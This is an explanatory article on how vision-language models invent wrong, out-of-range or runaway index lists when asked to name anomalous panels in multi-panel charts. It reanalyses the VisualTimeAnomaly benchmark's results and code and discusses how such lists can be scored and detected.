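# Invented index lists: how vision-language models fail when asked to list or count items in charts

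## What a model does when it lists the items in a chart

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer program that takes images and text as input and writes text. Some papers call this a "multimodal large language model". The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are VLMs, and people use them to describe photographs, pull figures out of documents and answer questions about charts.

The answer to a question about a chart often includes several items, such as the panels that show a fault or the points that lie far from a trend line. A VLM can answer with an index list, a row of numbers such as "[0, 2, 5]" that identifies items by their position. Sometimes it produces an invented index list, which has entries that the image does not support. The list may look sensible but identify the wrong items, contain an out-of-range index (a number that belongs to no item in the chart), or become a runaway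 list, which repeats or counts upward until the software stops it.

### A figure with 36 panels

*Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2025), a benchmark paper, includes a request that shows the whole process. The paper uses data sets in which many quantities vary over time, and plots each quantity as a small line chart in a grid. With 36 quantities, the image has six rows and six columns. In the simplest version, most panels show smooth sine or cosine waves, while a few show a triangle, square or sawtooth wave or a line that wanders at random. The plots have no axes because the question is only about their overall shape.

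The prompt tells the model that the panels are numbered from 0, left to right and top to bottom, and asks which ones are anomalous. It gives "[0, 2, 5]" as a sample answer and asks for an empty list if none are.

Suppose the odd panels are a square wave in the second row, third column, and a sawtooth wave in the fourth row, fourth column. A panel's number is 6*r* + *c*, where *r* is its row and *c* its column, both counted from 0. The square wave is panel 6 × 1 + 2 = 8 and the sawtooth wave is panel 6 × 3 + 3 = 21, so the correct answer is "[8, 21]".

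### From pixels to vectors

A language model calculates with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, so a VLM must first turn the image into vectors. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that produces the text, and a mechanism that joins the two.

Most current encoders first cut the image into small square patches. They flatten the pixels of each patch into a row of numbers and convert that row into a vector. Several layers of computation then combine information across patches, so each patch's final vector also reflects what lies around it. An image *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, cut into patches *P* pixels on a side, gives *HW*/*P*² patches. For example, a 512 by 512 pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches.

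*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used images of exactly this size to test how well VLMs copy out coloured grids. One of the models tested was Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, whose encoder produces a vector of 1,152 numbers for each patch. The model also encodes the patches' relative positions. Without this information, the sequence would not record which patch was above or beside another, and the model could not apply the numbering rule in the prompt.

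The language model usually receives fewer vectors than the encoder produced. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that compresses each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring vectors into one vector of the size the language model requires. This reduces the 1,024 patches to 256 "visual tokens". *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives 256 as the typical number for one tile, a fixed-size piece of a larger image. In models that split images into tiles, the encoder handles each tile separately, so patches in different tiles cannot exchange information until they reach the language model.

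If the figure with 36 panels filled a 512 by 512 image, each panel would be about 85 pixels wide and cover about 28 patches. After compression, about seven visual tokens would be left to represent each panel. Four of the five borders between columns would run through the inside of a patch, so some vectors would mix pixels from two panels. These numbers are only an illustration, because many VLMs accept larger images, which give each panel more patches.

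### From vectors to an answer

Text reaches the language model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Each token has its own vector. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in an earlier Qwen model, the vectors from the image join the vectors from the text in the model's input. The language model processes the picture and the question as one sequence of visual and text tokens.

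It then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(*aᵢ* | *a₁*, …, *aᵢ₋₁*, *V*, *T*)

Here *aᵢ* is the next token of the answer, *a₁* to *aᵢ₋₁* are the tokens already written, *V* is the set of visual tokens and *T* is the text of the question. The software picks one token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the most probable token. The anomaly benchmark used 0.4, so the same figure and question could produce different lists on different runs.

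For the example, the model might write an opening bracket, then "8", a comma, "21" and a closing bracket. (Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens.) After each number, the model can write a closing bracket, which ends the list, or a comma, which commits it to another entry whether or not the figure contains another odd panel. In ordinary generation, the software does not go back to delete tokens or check the numbers against the 36 panels, so it would not reject "400". Each new number depends on both the visual tokens and the list so far.

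Generation normally stops when the model produces an end token, which marks the answer as complete. Otherwise it stops at the output limit, the maximum number of tokens that the user or the software allows. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at four tokens per grid cell, plus 20 per row and 50 extra, up to a maximum of 2,048, so a six-by-six grid gets 314 tokens. They wanted to leave room for a full answer while avoiding what they call "infinite loops". In the anomaly benchmark, for example, one of the smaller models sometimes produced a list for the 36-panel figure that ran on to the limit.

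Many recent models also use the same loop to write out reasoning before they answer, which the user may never see, so even a short reply can follow a long computation. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked nine VLMs to count objects and reply with a single number. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer.

Training shapes these probabilities by rewarding the model for predicting the next token of a good answer. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this objective does not separately reward preserving the image's content in the visual tokens. The model has to keep that content only to the extent that it helps predict the text.

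### Counting, listing, indexing and transcription

The same figure can give rise to four different tasks, which papers on VLMs do not always keep apart.

| Task | What the answer contains | Correct answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | One number | 2 |
| Listing | A name or description of every matching item | The square wave in the second row and the sawtooth wave in the fourth |
| Indexing | The position number of every matching item | [8, 21] |
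| Transcription | A value for every item, matching or not | A six-by-six table with the wave type of all 36 panels |

Indexing adds a step to listing. The model has to find the odd panels and then convert their places in the grid into numbers. It can find the right panels and still number them incorrectly. An answer of "[9, 22]", for example, would suggest that the model had found both panels but started numbering from 1.

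The tasks also differ in how the length of the answer is determined. A count takes only a token or two. The model can work out the length of a transcription in advance. For example, Zhang and colleagues showed a grid of *N* × *N* coloured cells, gave each colour a number and asked for all *N*² numbers in order, so a three-by-three grid always needs nine. The length of an index list depends on the image. The prompt doesn't specify whether the right answer has no entries, two or 20, so the model has to determine when to stop as it writes the list.

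Counting also involves an implicit list. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) describe counting as finding every target and then adding them up. They trained VLMs on images with one to nine objects and tested them on images with 10 to 18. A version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained to give only the total was right 32% of the time. A second version, trained to write each object's coordinates before the total, was right 46% of the time. When a program counted the second version's coordinates, it got the right number 95% of the time. The model had usually produced the right number of points and then misreported how many there were.

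### Why a list is easier to check than a count

A count can be right by luck because errors in the search can cancel out. Li, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings*, give the example of a model that misses one door on a floor plan but still gets the correct total because it counts one unrelated symbol as a door.

Li and colleagues also scored the boxes that models drew around the symbols they had counted, for questions where the true positions were known. GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the right total for 30% of the questions in one set of floor plans and for 36% in a set about doors. Yet across all the questions with known positions, its boxes overlapped the true ones by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 100. Missing and malformed boxes scored zero, so trouble with the box format may explain part of this gap. Even so, the correct totals are poor evidence that the model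 had located the symbols.

Lucky guesses are even more likely when the counts are small. Of the 1,574 questions in Li and colleagues' test, 944 have an answer between one and five, so a model that can roughly estimate quantities will often give the exact number. A correct list is harder to guess. The 36 panels in the example form 630 possible pairs, so a model that named two panels at random would be right about once in 630 attempts.

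Each entry in a list is also a separate statement that someone can compare with the chart. Jia and colleagues built their test on this idea by letting models place numbered tags on an image and comparing each tag with the known positions of the objects. A tag could be on target, a duplicate of an earlier one or a "phantom" with no object near it, and an object without a tag counted as an omission. In one trial, the model placed 24 tags on a photograph of 25 apples. All 24 were on target, but the model missed one apple and answered 24. From the answer alone, a reader could tell that the count was off by one but not why.

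The same check works for index lists, and deciding what counts as a hit is easier because a panel number either belongs to an odd panel or does not. Jia and colleagues had to decide how close a tag must be to an object to count. These comparisons give precision, the share of listed items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the model listed.

### What "hallucination" means

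Researchers often call invented lists hallucinations. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) traces the word to super-resolution, the task of turning a coarse image into a sharper one, where inventing realistic detail was the purpose. Researchers later used it for a mismatch between a model's output and its input.

*OmniHallu* (2026) defines a hallucination, in the modern sense, as an output containing any claim that the input contradicts or does not support. By this standard, "[8, 22]" is a hallucination in the example because panel 22 shows an ordinary wave, and "[8, 400]" is one because there is no panel 400. The definition fits omissions less well, because "[8]" makes no false claim about panel 8 but is still a wrong answer to a request for every odd panel.

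Some authors use "hallucination" more narrowly or sort it into types. The anomaly benchmark's example is an ungrounded sequence of numbers that continues to the output limit, so a short, plausible wrong list might not qualify. *Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025), a study of damaged and partly covered charts, distinguishes several types, including made-up values, misread trends and confusion between chart elements. Here the word has the broad sense used in *OmniHallu*. It describes how an answer relates to the image without implying a cause, for which there are four competing explanations.

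A model may list items incorrectly because the vectors from the encoder no longer contain the details that the question depends on. The details may also be present in the vectors but not make it into the answer. Zhang and colleagues, and also *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), found that a model's internal vectors can hold better information than its answer. The model may also be continuing the pattern of its own text, because once a list reads "0, 1, 2, 3" the most likely next number is 4, whatever the image shows. Or the prompt and the answer format may encourage the error by asking for a list and supplying a sample list.

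## The recorded cases

The fullest public record of invented index lists comes from VisualTimeAnomaly, the benchmark in *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?*. The researchers released a first version in February 2025 and revised it for the 2026 Web Conference. They mainly wanted to know whether VLMs could find faults in a time series by looking at its plot, as people who monitor computer systems often do, and they came across the invented lists in the process.

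The study tested eight models, all from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Gemini-1.5-Flash, LLaVA-NeXT (72 and 8 billion parameters), and Qwen2-VL (72 and 7 billion). Their developers have since released several newer generations, so the results may not hold for current models.

### How VisualTimeAnomaly works

The benchmark contains about 12,400 images with nine types of anomaly, which the researchers group by scale. A point anomaly is a single value that lies too far from the expected one:

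|*xₜ* − *x̂ₜ*| > *δ*

*xₜ* is the value at time *t*, *x̂ₜ* is the expected value and *δ* is a threshold. An anomalous value may be extreme compared with the whole series or only with nearby points. A range anomaly is a stretch of the line with the wrong rhythm, slope or shape. A variate anomaly is an entire series that behaves differently from the others in the figure, such as the square wave among sine waves in the 36-panel example. Only variate anomalies involve figures with several panels.

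The researchers made 100 images for each type. Some series came from formulas and others from public archives of real measurements. In another set, they removed 5% to 25% of the data points, leaving gaps in the lines.

The multi-panel figures have 4, 9, 16, 25 or 36 panels. The code published with *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* sets the number of odd panels at random, from one to one less than the square root of the panel count. A nine-panel figure therefore has one or two odd panels, and a 36-panel figure has one to five. Every figure has at least one, so the empty list that the prompt allows is never the right answer.

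Each model received one image and one prompt, with no worked examples beyond the sample answer. In the revised version, the researchers ran the test three times. The code loads both LLaVA models with weights compressed to 4 bits each, while the Qwen models use 16 bits. This compression can reduce accuracy, so it may have contributed to LLaVA's errors.

Each scale has its own prompt. For points, the model must give positions on the horizontal axis, and the sample answer is "[2, 51, 106]". For ranges, it must give pairs of start and end positions. The multi-panel prompt includes the instruction "List one by one in a list" and the sample answer "[0, 2, 5]". Its wording is the same for every size of figure and doesn't give the number of panels or the highest valid panel number. For a four-panel figure, where the panels are numbered 0 to 3, the sample answer includes panel 5, which does not exist.

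Some models handled the smaller figures well. On nine-panel figures where the odd panels showed random walks and the rest showed sine and cosine waves, Gemini-1.5-Pro reached an F1 of 92.5 out of 100, while LLaVA-NeXT-8B reached 22.0. Gemini-1.5-Pro's scores fell as the number of panels grew.

### Lists that run to 997 and 999

The best-known example is LLaVA-NeXT-8B's answer for a 36-panel figure. As printed, the list runs from 0 to 50 without a gap, then skips with "..." to "995, 996, 997]". If the model wrote out the whole sequence, the list had 998 entries, and 962 of them refer to no panel.

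The researchers report this behaviour for an input with nine panels in the first version of the paper and for one with 36 in the revised version. With nine panels, 989 of the 998 entries would be out of range. The researchers attribute the failure to small models' difficulty in understanding the multi-panel prompt.

The first version also includes an answer from LLaVA-NeXT-8B that begins "[0, 2, 5, 8, 11, 14", continues in steps of three to 101, and, after an ellipsis, ends with 999. The first three entries are the sample answer from the prompt, and the following ones repeat the interval between its last two numbers. No figure in the benchmark has more than 36 panels, so most of the visible entries are out of range.

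According to the researchers, lists like these continue until the model reaches its token limit. The printed answers don't fit that description well:

- Both end with a closing bracket, which a list cut off by the limit would normally lack.
- The code's default limit is 8,192 tokens. Written out in full, the list from 0 to 997 has fewer than 5,000 characters, so it would fit even if every character took a whole token.
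- Both lists end just below 1,000, although one counts in ones and the other in threes. A fixed limit would have let the list that counts in threes reach a much higher number.

Either the model ended these lists itself or the researchers tidied up the endings for print.

It is also unclear whether the researchers or the model wrote the ellipsis. The list ends in 999, but the sequence 2, 5, 8, 11 would reach 998 and then 1,001. The researchers may have shortened a very long answer to fit the page, with the model breaking its pattern somewhere in the missing part. Or the model may have written "..." itself and jumped to a number that looked like a suitable end. The original answers would settle this, but the code repository does not include them.

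LLaVA-NeXT-8B probably did not usually answer with a full count from 0 to 997. Such a list includes all 36 panels, so its recall would be 100%. In the first version, the model's average recall on 36-panel figures made from sine and cosine waves was between 43.5% and 52.3%, depending on the type of odd panel, so at most about half of the scored answers can have listed every panel.

### Hallucinations per 100 samples

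The revised version of *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* adds a count of hallucinations for six of the eight models. The paper compares time series given as text, as images, and as both together. The results varied, as three of the models show.

| Model | Text | Image | Text and image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 100 | 76.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.7 | 0 | 97 |
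| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 56.6 |

The researchers do not define what they counted. The numbers never exceed 100, which suggests that the researchers counted faulty answers rather than faulty entries. Based on their decimals, the numbers also look like averages over three runs of 100 samples. For example, 229 faulty answers out of 300 would give 76.3%.

If the count covers multi-panel figures like those in the first version, it cannot include every list with a wrong entry. In that version, GPT-4o-mini's precision on nine-panel figures made from sine and cosine waves was between 8% and 33%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's was between 20% and 40%. Most of the panels they listed were wrong, yet both models have a count of 0 for images. The researchers probably counted only more obvious failures, such as out-of-range entries, runaway lists or answers in the wrong format.

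The published code does not settle the question. It calculates precision, recall and F1 but has no rule for identifying a hallucination, and it only handles image input. The scoring script drops panel numbers that are too high without a penalty, and it leaves any answer it cannot read as a list out of the average. The script also calls a function that its configuration file does not define, so the published copy cannot be exactly the code that produced the results.

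Surprisingly, the table shows no counted hallucinations for Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o-mini when they saw only an image, but almost all their answers contained one when they received only text. Without a definition, it is unclear what counted as a hallucination, but a model did not need to misread a picture to produce one. Of the three image-only results, only the 76.3 for LLaVA-NeXT-8B points to frequent trouble with the charts themselves.

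### Identical scores for different figures

The first version's results for nine-panel figures show a less obvious sign of invented lists. LLaVA-NeXT-8B scores exactly the same on three types of odd panel, and Qwen2-VL-7B scores the same on all four. The table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order, with Gemini-1.5-Pro for comparison.

| Type of odd panel | LLaVA-NeXT-8B, sine and cosine waves | Qwen2-VL-7B, real measurements | Gemini-1.5-Pro, sine and cosine waves |
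|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 15.25 / 44.50 / 22.19 | 19.32 / 35.50 / 24.50 | 53.05 / 56.50 / 51.15 |
| Square | 15.25 / 44.50 / 22.19 | 19.32 / 35.50 / 24.50 | 81.42 / 87.00 / 82.52 |
| Sawtooth | 15.25 / 44.50 / 22.19 | 19.32 / 35.50 / 24.50 | 80.25 / 84.50 / 80.47 |
| Random walk | 15.08 / 45.50 / 21.99 | 19.32 / 35.50 / 24.50 | 92.07 / 93.50 / 92.54 |

The meaning of these matches depends on how the researchers placed the odd panels. The code for *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* uses a random number generator to set the positions, but it starts from the same default seed for every type of anomaly and draws the same number of random values for each. With the default settings, the 17th triangle figure and the 17th square-wave figure, for example, therefore have odd panels in the same positions and differ only in the shape of those panels.

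Since the correct answers are the same for all four types, a model that gave the same lists each time would get the same scores. The simplest explanation for LLaVA-NeXT-8B's results is that its answers did not change when triangles became square waves. Gemini-1.5-Pro's scores varied widely across the same types, so the figures must have been different. This is an inference from the scores and the code, because the researchers do not discuss the matches.

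The scores also suggest that LLaVA-NeXT-8B named four existing panels for every figure. If so, an average precision of 15.25% over 100 figures would mean that 61 of its 400 entries were correct. To give a recall of 44.5%, 28 of these must come from figures with one odd panel and 33 from figures with two. A correct entry adds 0.4 to the F1 total in the first case and about 0.333 in the second, which gives an average F1 of 22.2%, and the reported 22.19% differs only because of rounding. No other fixed length fits all three scores.

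The printed answer that begins "[0, 2, 5, 8, 11" would produce such a list. In a nine-panel figure, the scoring script would keep 0, 2, 5 and 8 and drop everything above 8. In a four-panel figure, it would keep only 0 and 2. LLaVA-NeXT-8B's scores on four-panel figures are identical for all four types and fit a list of two panels, with a recall of 45% and a precision of exactly half that. The model may have continued the sample answer the same way for one figure after another. But any other list with four valid entries for nine panels and two for four panels would fit as well, and from 16 panels upward the scores no longer match across all the types.

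This calculation only works if the script could read all 100 answers to the nine-panel figures, and the script cannot read a list that contains "...". So if the model did give the long list in steps of three for these figures, it wrote the list without an ellipsis, and it is more likely that the researchers added the printed dots. That would still not explain the 999.

Qwen2-VL-7B's identical scores are weaker evidence that a model ignored the image. They are consistent with the model listing three panels for every figure, and the sample answer has three entries. But the code uses the same record of real measurements each time, so all 100 nine-panel figures show the same nine curves with one or two replaced. The model may have picked out the same ordinary curves from the image each time. With sine and cosine waves, where the background changes from figure to figure, its precision ranged from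 20% for sawtooth waves to 40% for random walks, so it evidently took some account of the image there.

### Similar failures outside charts

Other studies ask VLMs to list what is in images other than charts. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) had models describe images as nested lists of objects and their properties. A picture of a birthday party might become "[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]". An ordinary computer program then searched the lists for a rule, such as "contains a cake and candles", that separated one group of images from another.

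The program needs lists in the correct format. Kimi-VL, a small open model, produced malformed ones in about 13% of cases on COCOLogic, a set of photographs with logically complex rules. A malformed list may repeat an element endlessly or just lack a bracket, so the rate of runaway lists could be lower than 13%. On COCOLogic, Kimi-VL classified 70.1% of the test images correctly with the list method and 77.9% when it answered directly, but the method improved its results on the four other data sets. Wüst and colleagues name formatting errors as one of the factors that limited the method, but they do not measure how much of the drop on COCOLogic those errors caused.

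Some models also produced lists that were too short, leaving out the size of objects even when size was part of the rule and the models could perceive it. Such a list contains no invented items, but the program that uses it still gets an incomplete description of the image.

Numbered citations are closer to index lists. In *MMLONGCITE*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave 28 models long collections of numbered images, video frames and text passages. The models had to answer questions and cite the numbers of the items that supported their answers. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged both the answers and the citations.

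Small models often answered correctly but cited the wrong image numbers. On tasks that involved finding an item among many others, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.2 out of 100 for its answers but only 17.9 for its citations (measured by F1). Zhou and colleagues conclude that small models are "prone to generating hallucinated citations". A wrong citation can give the number of an irrelevant image or a number that no image has, which is an out-of-range index. The F1 score treats both errors the same way, so it doesn't show how often the models cited images that do not exist.

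One variant of this test closely resembles the multi-panel task. Zhou and colleagues joined 4 or 16 images into a single grid, but the models still had to cite each original image by its number. On questions about long documents, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's citation score fell from 56.9 with separate images to 33.7 with grids of 4 and 20.7 with grids of 16. Its answer score fell much less, from 65.0 to 61.3 and then 54.8. Gemini-3-Pro, which is much newer than the models in VisualTimeAnomaly, had citation scores of 87.1, 84.7 and 63.8 on the same questions. Models in this test could often still find the information they needed when they could not correctly identify which numbered image it came from.

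### Five types of invented index list

The recorded cases fall into five types, which can overlap. For example, a list that counts upward from 0 first includes every panel, then goes out of range, and becomes a runaway list if nothing stops it. The examples below all come from VisualTimeAnomaly. Those of the first two types are inferred from average scores, because the researchers printed no individual answers of these types.

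| Type | What the answer looks like | Recorded example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong | A short list of existing panels, many of them ordinary | Gemini-1.5-Pro, looking for square waves among 36 panels, had a precision of 31% and a recall of 32%. Its lists were probably about the right length, but most entries were wrong. |
| Everything listed | All or nearly all of the panels | Qwen2-VL-7B, on 36-panel figures of real measurements, had a recall of 83% to 87% but a precision of only 7% to 8%, about what a model would get by listing every panel. |
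| Out of range | Numbers that belong to no panel | LLaVA-NeXT-8B continued the sample answer in steps of three to 101 and beyond. |
| Runaway | A count or repetition that continues to the output limit | LLaVA-NeXT-8B counted from 0 to 997. The researchers describe this as running to the limit, although the printed list has a closing bracket. |
| Ellipsis | "..." in place of part of the list | Both printed LLaVA-NeXT-8B answers contain one, but the researchers may have added it to save space. |

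## How invented lists are detected and scored

A person can see at a glance that a list running to 997 is wrong for a 36-panel figure. A benchmark with thousands of answers needs a program to notice this. The program can make six checks, and only the last one requires the correct answer:

1. Did generation stop at the output limit?
2. Can the program read the answer as a list?
3. Is every entry in range?
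4. Does the list contain duplicates or long unbroken runs?
5. Does the list change when the image changes?
6. Does the list match the correct answer?

Researchers also have to decide how to treat an answer that fails a check. These decisions affect the score in the last check, so it helps to define that score first.

### Precision, recall and F1

Let *L* be the set of panels the model listed and *C* the set of correct panels. Then |*L*| is the number of panels in *L*, and |*L* ∩ *C*| is the number in both sets.

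precision = |*L* ∩ *C*| / |*L*|

recall = |*L* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

F1 = 2|*L* ∩ *C*| / (|*L*| + |*C*|)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It can never be more than twice the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high F1 through recall alone.

In the 36-panel figure, panels 8 and 21 are the odd ones out. A model that lists every panel from 0 to 35 has a recall of 100%, but its precision is 2/36, or 5.6%, and its F1 is 4/38, or 10.5%.

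Zhang and colleagues use a similar measure, intersection over union, to score one colour at a time in their grids. It divides the number of items that appear in both the model's answer and the correct answer by the number that appear in at least one of them. Without a penalty for extra items, a model that called every cell blue would get a perfect score for finding blue cells. In the panel example, listing everything gives an intersection over union of 2/36.

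### Answers that reach the output limit

Software that runs a language model usually reports whether the model produced an end token or reached the output limit. When a model lists indices for 36 panels, reaching a generous limit is a clear sign of trouble, since even a list of all 36 takes fewer than 150 tokens. The sign is less clear for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning may use up the available tokens.

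An answer can stop by itself and still be bad. For example, the list from 0 to 997, as printed, ends with a closing bracket, so it might well pass this check.

Loops that run to the limit are also a problem in optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of scanned pages into text. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report a "degeneration rate" for each model alongside its accuracy. The two models they developed for their company, Dharma-AI, have rates of 0.40% and 0.20%. Even low rates matter because looping answers are so long. In some cases, a single loop nearly doubled the computing time for a set of requests.

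### Answers that the program cannot read

A program can leave an unreadable answer out of the average, score it as zero or try other ways of reading it. The published VisualTimeAnomaly script leaves such answers out, which seems to have raised some of GPT-4o's scores.

In the first version of *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, two of GPT-4o's average recall scores for four-panel figures appear to leave out some of the 100 figures. Each figure has exactly one odd panel, so its recall is either 0% or 100%, and the average over 100 figures must be a whole-number percentage. For most models it is, but GPT-4o's recall for triangle waves is 79.76%. The only fraction with a denominator of 100 or less that rounds to 79.76% is 67/84, so this average apparently covers 84 figures. GPT-4o's recall for sawtooth waves, 91.57%, corresponds to 76/83.

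The missing answers were probably unreadable, although the requests to OpenAI's servers may have failed instead. If the script had scored the missing answers as zero, GPT-4o's F1 for triangle waves would have been 55.8% instead of 66.5%.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure how well models read a grid, not how well they follow formatting instructions, so their program tries three methods in turn:

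- It reads the whole answer as a Python list.
- If that fails, it searches for rows in a pattern such as "ROW1=[...]".
- If that also fails, it extracts every whole number from the answer. When there are exactly as many numbers as cells, it arranges them into a grid.

An answer that none of the three methods can read gets a cell accuracy of 0%. The last method is lenient, but it can still make errors. If a model adds "Here is the 6 by 6 grid", the program finds 38 numbers instead of 36 and rejects a matrix that may be perfect. If one row lacks a number and a later row has one too many, the program accepts the answer because the total is right, but it puts the cells in between one place off.

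### Ellipsis answers

An ellipsis leaves it unclear which panels the model has named. Suppose the answer is "[0, 1, 2, ..., 35]" and the odd panels are again 8 and 21. If the scoring program reads only the printed numbers, it finds panels 0, 1, 2 and 35, all of them ordinary, so the F1 is 0. If it fills in the gap, it finds all 36 panels, and the F1 is 10.5%. If it rejects the answer, it either scores it 0 or leaves it out.

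Reading the numbers literally can also raise a model's score. If the odd panels were 2 and 21, one of the four printed numbers would be correct and the F1 would be 2/6, or 33.3%. That is more than three times the score for writing out the whole list.

A gap in a list can be filled in only if the pattern is clear. LLaVA-NeXT-8B's list moves in steps of three, but its ending does not fit that pattern, so any expansion would be a guess.

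Common software tools also handle ellipses differently. Python treats three dots as a legal value, so its standard function for reading lists accepts the answer and returns four numbers and a placeholder. Tools for reading JSON, a common data format, reject it. Neither *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* nor Zhang and colleagues state a rule for ellipses. The safest policy is to count these answers separately and publish the average both with and without them.

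### Entries that are out of range

A program given the number of panels can easily find an out-of-range entry. It can then count the entry as a wrong answer, drop it, or reject the whole list. The table shows how each choice affects the score when panels 8 and 21 are the odd ones out.

| Answer | Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 35 | Count every entry | 5.6% | 100% | 10.5% |
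| 0 to 997 | Count every entry | 0.2% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 0 to 997 | Drop out-of-range entries | 5.6% | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0 to 997 | Reject the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| [8, 400] | Count every entry | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| [8, 400] | Drop out-of-range entries | 100% | 50% | 66.7% |

The VisualTimeAnomaly script drops entries for panels that don't exist. A model that counts to 997 therefore gets the same score as one that stops at the last panel, and a model that invents panel 400 gets a precision of 100%. Dropping these entries makes some sense if the only aim is to measure which real panels a model noticed, but it removes the clearest evidence of an invented list.

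### Duplicates and runs

Duplicates are easy to miss because they disappear when a program turns a list into a set. If the correct answer is "[8, 21]", then "[8, 8, 8, 21]" gets full marks. The program has to check for duplicates before it calculates the score.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tokens are Anchors*, define several measures of repetition. They studied diffusion models, which fill in many tokens of an answer at a time instead of writing from left to right. The adjacent repetition rate is the share of neighbouring tokens that are identical. For an answer with *M* tokens, *y*₁ to *y_M*, it is:

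number of positions where *yᵢ* = *yᵢ₋₁* / (*M* − 1)

They also record the longest, average and 95th-percentile lengths of runs of identical tokens. The 95th percentile shows how long the worst runs are without depending on a single answer. The sample repetition rate is the share of answers with any repetition. An answer with one repeated word counts the same as one with a hundred, so this rate can be much higher than the adjacent rate. In one test with 512-token answers, 85% of the answers contained a repetition, but only 13.9% of neighbouring tokens were identical.

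These measures would miss most failures if applied directly to index lists. In "5, 5, 5, 5", commas separate the numbers, so no two neighbouring tokens match and the adjacent repetition rate is zero. Comparing entries instead of tokens catches this list but still misses "0, 1, 2, 3", where every entry is different.

A program can detect upward counting by comparing the steps, or differences, between consecutive entries. One list from LLaVA-NeXT-8B begins "[0, 2, 5, 8, 11" and has 35 entries before the ellipsis. The first step is 2 and the other 33 are all 3, so 32 of the 33 neighbouring pairs of steps match, a repetition rate of 97%.

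A run of consecutive panel numbers can be correct, because neighbouring panels may all be anomalous. But a 36-panel figure in VisualTimeAnomaly has at most five anomalous panels, so a list with six consecutive numbers must contain a mistake.

### Detectors that work during generation

Some detectors look for loops while the model is still writing, so the software can stop early. An early example comes from Nougat, a model from Meta that converts scientific papers into text. Blecher and colleagues (2023) found that it got stuck repeating itself on 1.5% of their test pages. Searching for exact repeats was not enough, because the model sometimes changed a few words each time or numbered the repetitions.

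Their detector instead tracks the score the model gives its most likely token at each step. This score keeps rising and falling in ordinary text but settles into a regular pattern in a loop. The detector measures how much the score varies within 15-token windows and flags the answer if that variation becomes and stays steady. During generation, it looks only at the last 200 tokens.

The same method might catch a list that counts upward, since each number is easy to predict from the one before. But a correct transcription of a single-colour grid is also easy to predict, so the method could stop a correct answer.

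Cardoso and colleagues mention repetition detectors and automatic retries as common safeguards in working systems, and note that both use extra computing time. A rule that uses less computing time for index lists is to stop the output as soon as the model writes a number higher than the last panel's or repeats an earlier entry.

### Lists that ignore the image

A short list of existing panels can pass all of these checks and still be unrelated to the figure. Researchers can test for this by moving the odd panels and asking the same question again. If the odd panels move from positions 8 and 21 to 3 and 30, a model that uses the image should change its list.

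Changing the shape of the odd panels leaves the correct answer the same, so a model that found every odd panel would get identical scores for each shape. Identical scores are therefore not enough to detect an invented list. LLaVA-NeXT-8B's identical scores for triangle and square waves are suspicious because most of its entries were also wrong.

Random variation between runs complicates this test. Researchers need to run the model on the original figure several times and check whether moving the panels changes the answers more than rerunning the original does.

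### What a model can score without looking

An F1 of 12% may suggest that a model has seen at least something in a figure, but guessing also earns points. Suppose that *m* of *n* items are correct and a model lists *k* items at random. On average, *km*/*n* of its entries are correct, so its expected F1 is:

2(*km*/*n*) / (*k* + *m*)

This number rises with *k*. A model that can't see the figure therefore does best by listing everything.

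The next table compares the F1 scores for listing everything with those of three models in the first version of *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?*. The odd panels show triangle waves, and the others show sine or cosine waves. The scores for listing everything are based on the assumption that the code chooses each permitted number of odd panels equally often.

| Panels | Every panel listed | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Pro |
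|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 66.5 | 71.8 |
| 9 | 28.2 | 22.2 | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| 16 | 21.9 | 19.0 | 32.0 | 40.1 |
| 25 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 28.0 |
| 36 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |

LLaVA-NeXT-8B scores lower than this blind strategy at every size. With 36 panels, GPT-4o also scores lower, and Gemini-1.5-Pro is barely ahead. Across eight models and four types of odd panel, 24 of the 32 scores for 36 panels are below 15.1%. Because the script drops out-of-range entries, a model that counted to 997 every time would score higher than all 24.

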